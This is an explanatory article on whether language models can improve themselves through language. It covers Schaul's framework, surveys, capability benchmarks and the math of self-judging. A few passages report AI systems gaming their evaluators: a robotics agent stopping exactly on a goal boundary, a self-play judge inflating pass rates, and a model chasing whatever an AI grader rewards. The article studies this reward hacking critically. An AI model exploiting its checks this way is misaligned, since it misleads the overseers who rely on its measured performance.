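# Recent progress in language models and the plausibility of self-improvement within language

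## What would it mean for a language model to improve itself using only language?

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is a process in which a system's own outputs shape its later learning and its measured performance rises. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite helps. Language models have made the idea more practical. They read and write text, code and formal proofs, and some researchers think a system could improve mainly by producing such language, judging it and learning from it, with little or no outside input.

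### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives passages from an enormous collection of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network assigns a higher probability to the actual continuation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions well.

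In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a result matches the answer key or a program passes its tests. The version with automatic checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

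People are involved in almost every stage of improving a language model. They wrote most of the original training text, and data workers clean, filter and label it. Others write example answers or rank the model's attempts, which makes post-training labour-intensive, although artificial training data is beginning to reduce the work. Even automatic checks rely on problems that people collected and answer keys or tests that people wrote. Engineers decide what to train next and whether the result is good enough to release.

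Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons for wanting to depend less on human supervision. First, expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale. Second, once a model matches its supervisors in some field, their ratings may no longer contain enough information to improve it. More funding can ease the first problem but not the second, because there are no human raters better than the best people available. The second problem is milder where answers can be checked, because people can use an answer key to grade solutions they could not have produced themselves.

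### A closed system and an outside observer

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Tom Schaul (2024) of Google DeepMind considers the extreme case, in which human input stops altogether. He starts from a closed system, which changes over time but has no inputs or outputs. The system contains an agent that learns and does have inputs and outputs. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance, either by watching it or by testing a copy of it. If performance keeps rising, the system and the observer together make up an improvement process.

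Because the system is closed, the agent never receives the observer's judgement. It has to learn from a stand-in for that judgement inside the system, such as a reward function, a store of preference data, or a critic. Schaul calls these stand-ins proxies. The proxy must include whatever the observer cares about, at least implicitly, before the system closes.

Schaul calls an improvement process self-improvement if the agent's outputs influence what it later learns from. Self-improvement is recursive if the outputs and inputs are of a compatible kind, so that outputs can become inputs, and recursive self-improvement is "Socratic learning" if that shared kind is language. Schaul illustrates this with a circle of philosophers, beginning with Socrates and his disciples, who deliberate undisturbed for millennia without observing the outside world.

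A language model that learns only from its own output cannot discover tomorrow's weather by deliberating. But it could still learn something new, because even a small set of rules can have consequences that nobody has worked out. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Schaul claims that language could support the same kind of growth over a far wider range of skills.

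### Feedback, coverage and scale

He sets three conditions: feedback, coverage and scale. Feedback must match what the observer wants, and keep matching it as the agent changes. It must also be informative enough to learn from, so it can't be too rare, too noisy or too late. Coverage means that the agent's self-generated data must continue to include every area the observer cares about, even though the agent can't see the observer's test tasks. Scale means enough computation, memory and capacity for the learning.

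A toy example, not taken from Schaul, shows how each can fail. The observer wants a model that can add any two whole numbers below a million, and tests copies of it on random pairs. At first the model adds correctly except that it drops the carry, so it gives 75 for 47 + 38. It sets itself sums, answers them, and learns from the score it receives. The flawed method gives the right total only when none of the six columns produces a carry. Two random digits add up to less than ten 55% of the time, so this happens with probability 0.55⁶, or about 2.8%.

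Suppose the model scores its own answer by adding the numbers again and passing the answer if the totals agree. This feedback fails because both totals contain the same flaw and so always agree. The internal score is perfect, but training entrenches the error and the observer still measures 2.8%.

If a calculator does the marking instead, every mark is correct. But the model also chooses the sums, and it earns a point for each right answer. It always gets sums like 21 + 34 right and sums like 47 + 38 wrong, so training pushes it towards sums that need no carrying until it sets itself nothing else. The internal score is perfect again, and the observer's figure is still 2.8%. Coverage has failed even though the marking is correct. As Schaul points out more generally, a signal that never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one does not guarantee that the agent will ever find the better one.

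Even with the calculator and randomly drawn sums, the process can still fail if it stops after a few hundred sums or if the network is too small to represent carrying. The network can't memorise the sums instead, because there are a trillion possible pairs. More computing power fixes this failure of scale, so Schaul treats scale as a practical and perhaps temporary matter and concentrates on feedback and coverage.

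Bad feedback occurs in practice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a self-play experiment in which the model's own judge passed 72% of its outputs at first and 94% later, while accuracy against hidden answers stayed at 20%. They also describe a robotics project that ran for 123 rounds and accepted only changes that passed its tests, including trials on fresh scenes. The robot never completed the target task. The evaluator counted anything within a spherical boundary as having reached the goal, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the surface. Both cases fit Schaul's warning that reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself.

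Schaul's abstract treats the three conditions as jointly sufficient for mastering any capability, while the body of the paper introduces them as necessary. He argues for them from experience with reinforcement learning and offers no theorem. Their sufficiency is nearly true by definition, because little else can go wrong if the signal is right, the data cover everything that matters and resources are ample. The substantive question is whether anyone can build a system that meets the conditions.

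In 2024 Schaul thought that no existing training method supplied adequate feedback. Text prediction is grounded in real data, but it matches users' purposes poorly and gives no guidance beyond that data. Human preferences match those purposes by definition, but a system that collects them is no longer closed. A reward model, which is a network trained to imitate stored preferences, can run inside a closed system, but the agent can learn to exploit its errors. Verifiable rewards avoid these problems in mathematics and code, which is a large exception, but Schaul wrote that well-defined measures in language are often limited to narrow tasks. He proposed combining many "language games", which are exchanges with fixed rules and a score at the end. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, another group at Google DeepMind, still listed the lack of evaluation that can keep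 pace with improving systems among the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement, and called the problem unsolved.

### Why language

A language model takes in and produces text, so it can read, criticise or train on its own essays, proofs and programs directly. A robot sends out motor commands but receives camera images, so it needs the physical world or a simulator to turn its commands into images before it can learn from what it did.

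Language can also express many levels of abstraction. One page can contain a calculation, the strategy behind it, an objection to the strategy and a doubt about the objection, and the same model can write and read all of them. So an agent and its critic can both work in language, whereas in most other domains they would use different media.

The third attraction is that people can build new languages inside an existing one. Formal mathematics and programming languages both grew out of natural language, and both allow mechanical checking. This can help with feedback, because a claim that is hard to assess in English may become checkable once somebody restates it as code or a formal proof. Schaul's example, a closed system searching for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, relies on a proof checker, and he concedes that this avoids most of the difficulty of feedback.

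Researchers disagree about whether language is enough for intelligence in general. Schaul draws on the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that thought may not require sensory grounding. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility of an "abstraction barrier", where today's systems, which learn mainly from concepts people have already formed, may be unable to form new ones from raw data, something scientists have repeatedly had to do. If so, a process confined to language would be good at working out the consequences of existing ideas but poor at replacing them.

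Schaul briefly adds another reason for optimism: "it does not hurt that AI competence on language domains has drastically improved recently". He offers no measurements to support this, and he says early on that "we pay no heed to near-term feasibility or constraints". His remark is therefore a premise to be tested, namely that a more competent model supplies better feedback or wider coverage, or at least a better starting point. However, one of his footnotes suggests that systems that begin with broad competence, as language models do, may be less efficient at learning beyond it than systems such as AlphaZero that begin from nothing.

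### Three processes with one name

Schaul cites early examples as varied as a system that rewrites its own prompts, an agent called Voyager that stores useful programs in a library as it plays Minecraft, and the AI Scientist, which writes research papers and reviews them. Research has since become more varied, and "self-improvement" now covers at least three processes with very different consequences.

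A model can improve an answer by drafting, criticising and rewriting it, as in the Self-Refine method of 2023. This doesn't change the weights, so once the exchange ends the model is no better at the next problem. A model can also train on its own output. In STaR, a method from 2022, the model writes worked solutions, trains on those that reach the correct answer, and repeats the cycle. Training updates the weights, so the improvement lasts, as do any errors in the solutions that were kept. Finally, models can do AI research by proposing methods, running experiments and changing the code, data or hardware used to build later systems. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve found faster routines for matrix multiplication and better scheduling for data centres, which Google used in its own AI infrastructure.

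*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) is the broadest survey of this work, covering 1,250 preprints from 2024 to 2026. Its categories are slightly different because it groups papers by what the system improves.

| What the system improves | What this includes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | Revised answers; weights adjusted during use; prompts, tools and memory | 393 |
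| Its weights, through training | Self-generated data, rewards and problems | 340 |
| Its evaluator | Judges, verifiers, reward models, scoring rubrics | 318 |
| The research process | AI scientists; automated discovery of algorithms | 139 |
| (Theory, limits and safety) | Conditions and bounds on all of the above | 60 |

The top row covers both revising an answer and changes that outlast a single exchange. The evaluator has its own row because all the other processes depend on one. According to the survey, every such loop is in effect a claim that some signal can replace human judgement.

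The counts show little more than where researchers are busy. The authors began with 871 papers from searches on seven topics, then added 379 on subjects those searches had under-represented, including evaluators, so the 318 partly reflects that choice. They sorted the papers mostly by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, and a single annotator made corrections. They estimate that about 54 of the added papers are off topic. Nearly three quarters of the whole collection dates from 2026, so it is too early to know which work will last. The collection includes work from inside the leading companies only where they chose to publish it.

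The survey also separates bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from an open-ended kind, in which it also changes the standard or the procedure for making improvements. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers concern the bounded kind. The word "recursive" in a title is not a reliable sign of the open-ended kind. In the separate audit by Chen and colleagues (a different Chen), 90 studies described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 26 of them claimed that the procedure for making improvements had improved, and 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget.

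### How much is left to people

The same survey grades systems by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as when a programmer approves code suggested by a model. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal drives the changes while people audit the results and control what is deployed. In the survey's "closed loop", the system generates, validates and applies changes with no human review. Most published work falls in the middle grade. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, has since adopted the same three grades.

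Schaul uses "closed" differently from the survey. His system receives nothing from outside, so a system that trains on each day's customer messages without human review would be closed by the survey's test but open by his. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses a third sense, in which a loop is closed to the extent that its data and evaluator come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. AlphaZero meets Schaul's definition but is not closed in this sense, because the rules of the game determine who won. The distinction matters because some fear that models degrade when they train on their own output, and the paper attributes this danger to loops without an independent signal. Yang and colleagues require less closure than any of these definitions. The process must run without continuous human supervision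 and each round must build on earlier ones, but it can use outside verifiers and even teacher models.

Companies also have their own definitions of self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. It describes five stages: people writing all the code, chatbots supplying snippets, agents editing whole files, agents running code and delegating hours of work to other agents, and finally "closing the loop". Anthropic placed itself at the fourth stage, with people still choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. In September 2026, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, reported that some leading companies use the term more loosely, for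 any feedback from AI into model improvement. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, because engineers have been using one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

Schaul's recursion and Anthropic's work through different channels, which Genewein and colleagues compare to genetic and cultural evolution. Improvement through code and designs resembles genetic change, while improvement through reusable products of thought, such as proofs, papers and software tools, resembles cultural change. (They add a third channel, the division of labour among many agents.) Schaul's Socratic learning is cultural in this sense because a system can improve without a change to its design, as AlphaZero did when it became superhuman. The automated AI research that Anthropic describes can change the design itself. Progress in one is weak evidence of progress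 in the other. A company could automate most of its research while its models still learned from human data and ratings, and a model could keep learning from its own proofs while people designed every network.

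## How much more capable have language models become, and how is this measured?

Researchers now have many measures of the gains in competence that Schaul mentioned, from a model's error in predicting text to the length of the programming tasks it can finish. Nearly all show fast improvement since 2022, but they give different dates for when progress sped up, and most are based on tasks that a computer can grade.

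### Prediction error

Pre-training teaches a network to predict text, so the most direct test of a base model is how well it predicts text it has never seen. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate this in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like", and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does the same for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. That average is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss.

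As an invented example, suppose the tester scores only the last two words, and the model gave "like" a probability of 1/2 and "chocolate" a probability of 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that power, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

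In November 2026 OpenAI released this number for 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says the newest models are below 0.8. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. These gains multiply with each token, so a model at 0.76, the level at which Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results, would give a 100-token stretch of that code a probability about ten billion times higher than a model at 0.99 would.

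Most of the fall in log-perplexity is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one. The steeper line covers only about nine months of releases, so its exact slope is very uncertain. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

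Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, even though OpenAI's products improved enormously over those years. He concludes that nearly all of that progress came from post-training and from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Perplexity alone therefore did not capture the largest change from 2023 to 2025. Pachocki concedes that such reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity at all.

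The shape of the graph is also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the rule for cutting text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model with longer tokens can look worse per token while being just as good per line of code. An uncorrected change could have hidden some improvement in the flat years, but it would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but possible because the held-out sample is small.

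Even with perfect data, nobody could yet compare OpenAI's numbers with those of other companies, which train and test on different text. Nor can any model reach zero error, because code contains arbitrary choices such as variable names, and nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from such choices. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, the numbers will change less but each improvement will mean more.

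### How long a task can a model finish?

Perplexity doesn't directly measure what a model can do for people. With its time horizon, METR tried to express ability in a unit people understand, hours of skilled human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts; for some, it uses expert estimates. The suite contains over a hundred tasks, all of which a program can score.

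METR then connects the model to software that lets it run commands and use tools, and gives it six attempts at each task. Staff look through suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's human length. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

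METR first estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdko, 2025), relays METR's 80% figure of 25 minutes. These two points give a β of about 0.8, and the resulting curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete 26% of tasks that take a person eight hours. Extended to shorter tasks, the curve puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute, although METR declines to publish such figures because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

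So a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can be trusted with two-hour jobs. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The two hours refer to how long people take, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster. METR also warns that its human testers are unfamiliar with each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time, and measuring against that employee would give the model a shorter horizon.

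*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR added an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
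| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The estimate for GPT-5 is 3 hours here rather than 2 hours 17 minutes. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in March, and revisions like these can change a model's estimate even when the model is the same.

### Working out a doubling time

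If horizons grow exponentially, the doubling time is the number of months between two models divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 came 35 months after GPT-4, and the horizon grew from 4 minutes to 720 over that period. This is a factor of 180, or about 7.5 doublings, so the horizon doubled every 4.7 months.

Horizons doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and about every 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, found nearly the same rates in METR's full data, with a doubling every 7 months on the older trend and about every 3.5 months since 2024. Doubling every 7 months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.5 months multiplies it by more than 10.

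These calculations depend heavily on how far apart the two points are. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Over the 35 months since GPT-4, that uncertainty hardly matters, because the doubling time stays between 3.5 and 5.6 months. Over the six months since GPT-5, the central estimates give a doubling every 3 months, but the interval allows anything from about 6 weeks to 8 months. In February 2026, the last two points alone were therefore consistent with either a sharp acceleration or a slowdown.

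### Half the time, or four times in five

METR chose a 50% success rate because it is the easiest point on the curve to measure, but most uses need a higher rate. A process that must complete ten tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, will finish about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per task, it will finish about 11% of the time. A model that revises and trains on its own work is this kind of process unless something catches the failures along the way.

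METR considers the trends at 50% and 80% success rates very similar. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* disagreed when the result for Claude Opus 4.6 came out, because the model was well above the old trend at 50% but in line with earlier models at 80%. One explanation they discussed was noise in the 50% figures. This is plausible because a strong model's 50% horizon falls among METR's longest tasks, which are few, and its 80% horizon falls among tasks of a few hours, which are more numerous. Either way, the 80% horizon kept rising. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts it at about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That is nearly ten times METR's original figure for GPT-5 from less than a year earlier, though the set of tasks has since been revised.

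### When models outgrow the test

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks the model could not do. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it. The hardest tasks in its suite take a person about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee in an interview that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR (2026) released the enlarged suite in January, it admitted that few of the tasks were beyond the newest models, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called the suite nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview therefore mostly reflects the longest horizon the suite can measure.

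The same has happened to older tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, covers subjects from history to genetics. Lee reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the result. The scores flattened because of the exam's limits, so they don't show whether models stopped improving.

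When models can complete nearly all the tasks in METR's benchmark, its estimates spread out instead of bunching near a maximum as they do on other benchmarks. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up a month of work to do it.

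METR nevertheless extended the range in November 2026 with an update whose title describes the situation fairly, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and that METR found some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Naam also reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal capability index, so the estimate depends on the old relation between index scores and horizons still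 holding.

### One scale for many tests

Combining many benchmarks is another way to measure progress when individual tests become too easy. A model from 2022 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, because any test easy enough to measure the older model is too easy to measure the newer one. But each shares useful tests with models released in between, and those shared tests can link the whole series.

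The research institute Epoch AI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version that its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses for mathematics, each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a value a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. When a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance; one more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and three more units raise it to 95%. An algorithm finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results at once. A question that every model answers correctly barely helps to rank them, so the estimates depend more on harder questions as models improve.

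The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch sets the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch has measured a rise of 14 points a year at the frontier since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

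Naam cites a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% time horizon has accompanied a gain of five ECI points. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. Both are close to the rates in METR's own data. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence, because the rule came from models that METR had already measured.

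### Did progress accelerate?

In April 2026 Epoch tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, its own mathematics index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On all four, a straight line means steady progress. For the METR measure, it means that the horizon has a constant doubling time.

Epoch compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. It judged them on prediction because a flexible curve can fit past data whether or not it predicts well. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A single straight line did worse than the alternatives on three of the four measures. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest,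 did best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the pair of lines, so the data show that progress sped up but not what kind of curve it follows.

The analysis also cannot isolate the cause, because within a few months companies began to use more reinforcement learning, use more computation for each answer and let models write out their reasoning. The frontier line also mixes companies with different histories. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the doubling of the ECI's slope in 2024 reflected an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, by about the same amount but at a different time, and the frontier as a whole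 did not speed up twice.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best and no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working within such tight limits. The result is weak evidence against acceleration, because the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era. But it fits with the fact that the other three measures come mostly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and therefore easy to both test and train on. The benchmarks that show the fastest progress therefore cover the fields where models have had the best feedback.

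### Two results outside software engineering

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tries to test models on something their training did not cover. It puts a model into small game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the model has to work out both by acting. At launch, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

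The jump took eight months, which is evidence against the view that models improve only on the kinds of problems their developers specifically trained them on. But the 30-point difference between the two setups is a reason to interpret the jump cautiously. A benchmark measures a model together with the software around it, and changing that software can affect the score as much as moving to a new generation of model.

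The other result comes from theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations, so that no model could have memorised the answers. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions.

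That last detail shows how a strong model can become too capable for its graders as well as for its exam. It is a small instance of the problem Yang and colleagues raised about supervisors who know no more than the model they rate. Physicists could still settle the disputes here because the calculations were well defined. This kind of test does not show whether a model can choose a calculation worth doing.

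### Work that no program can mark

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic score, unlike most jobs. Lee observes that at work it is sometimes unclear which task needs doing, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether a task was done well. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running tests on it. Horizons also grew exponentially in other fields METR studied, but from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

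The best models of late 2026 still show this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, and says it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, a benchmark graded by another model could overstate its ability.

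Naam goes further and calls the charts badly misleading. He calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, far below what the benchmarks suggest. His comparison is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a length of ordinary working time. But success on messy work has risen too, so the improvement isn't limited to benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

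METR's November update included some tasks whose results are harder to check. Models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. They also designed new evaluations of AI, but according to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. This failure is more serious for self-improvement than a missed physics question, because a system that has to improve without outside help must invent its own tests, and a bad test can misdirect every later round of training.

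## Why would a more competent model be better at improving itself?

Training a model on its own work requires three roles: a proposer sets tasks, a solver attempts them, and a judge tells good attempts from bad ones. People or ordinary software can fill any of these roles, but a single language model can also fill all three if it receives different instructions for each. Yang and colleagues propose that the model also manage the training, which people do in the experiments below.

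A more competent proposer can write problems that make sense and are near the limit of what the solver can do. A more competent solver is right more often, which matters because training can only reinforce an answer the model has given. If the solver attempts each problem eight times and each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, it will get at least one right answer to learn from on about 8% of the problems. If each attempt has a 10% chance, that rises to about 57%.

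The benefit to the judge is less certain. A more competent model has more information about what a right answer looks like, but its own mistakes are also harder to spot.

### Early demonstrations

Researchers gave these roles to models one at a time. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the model the solver and kept human questions and an answer key. The researchers applied a cycle of solving, filtering and retraining to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using ten worked examples and thousands of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. When the model failed a question, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it, because otherwise it would have learned nothing from the questions it couldn't solve.

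GPT-J reached 72.5% this way, compared with 60.0% when trained on the answers alone. A version of GPT-3 thirty times the size of GPT-J, trained on the answers, scored 73.0%. But GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the first round works only if the model already does better than chance.

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, write 32 solutions to each question. Instead of using an answer key, they treated the most common answer as correct and trained the model on every solution that reached it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5% with a single attempt, and from 74.4% to 82.1% with a vote over many attempts. The trained model was about as accurate in one attempt as the original had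 been with a vote. Voting also depends on competence, since it picks the right answer only when the model reaches that answer more often than any particular wrong one.

Self-Instruct, another method from 2022, used the model as a proposer. GPT-3 wrote new instructions and responses from a small set of human-written tasks, and these then served as training data. Huang and colleagues tested this role by showing PaLM ten real maths questions and having it write more. Training on its own questions raised PaLM's single-attempt accuracy to 66.2%, and this gain was a little over half the gain from training on real questions. They tested only one model as a proposer, so the result does not show whether a stronger model would write better questions.

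### What a judge adds

Suppose a share p of the solver's answers is right, and the judge accepts right answers at a rate t and wrong answers at a rate f. Out of N answers, the judge accepts ptN right ones and (1 − p)fN wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that is right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The effect is simpler in terms of odds. Before judging, the odds that an answer is right are p/(1 − p). Among accepted answers, the odds are pt/((1 − p)f), so judging multiplies the odds by t/f.

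A judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3 accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 30% of the time, then out of 100 answers the judge accepts, on average, 24 right ones and 21 wrong ones, so 53% of the accepted answers are right. If the solver is right only 8% of the time, the same judge accepts an average of 6.4 right answers and 27.6 wrong ones, so the weaker solver would train on a set that is only 19% right.

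A judge no better than chance accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so t/f is 1 and filtering doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. It only makes the training set smaller, however strict the judge is. If the judge accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones (f > t), the accepted set is worse than the original.

The formula also implies diminishing returns. The judge in this example adds the most, 24 percentage points, when the solver is right about 38% of the time. When the solver is right 95% of the time, the judge adds only three points, because few errors remain to filter out.

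Reinforcement learning does more than filter, but the comparison between t and f still matters. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled a common form of it, in which the solver makes a group of attempts and training favours those that score above the group's average. If w is the share of wrong answers, then in their model

rate of change of w = −η (t − f) w² (1 − w)² / σ

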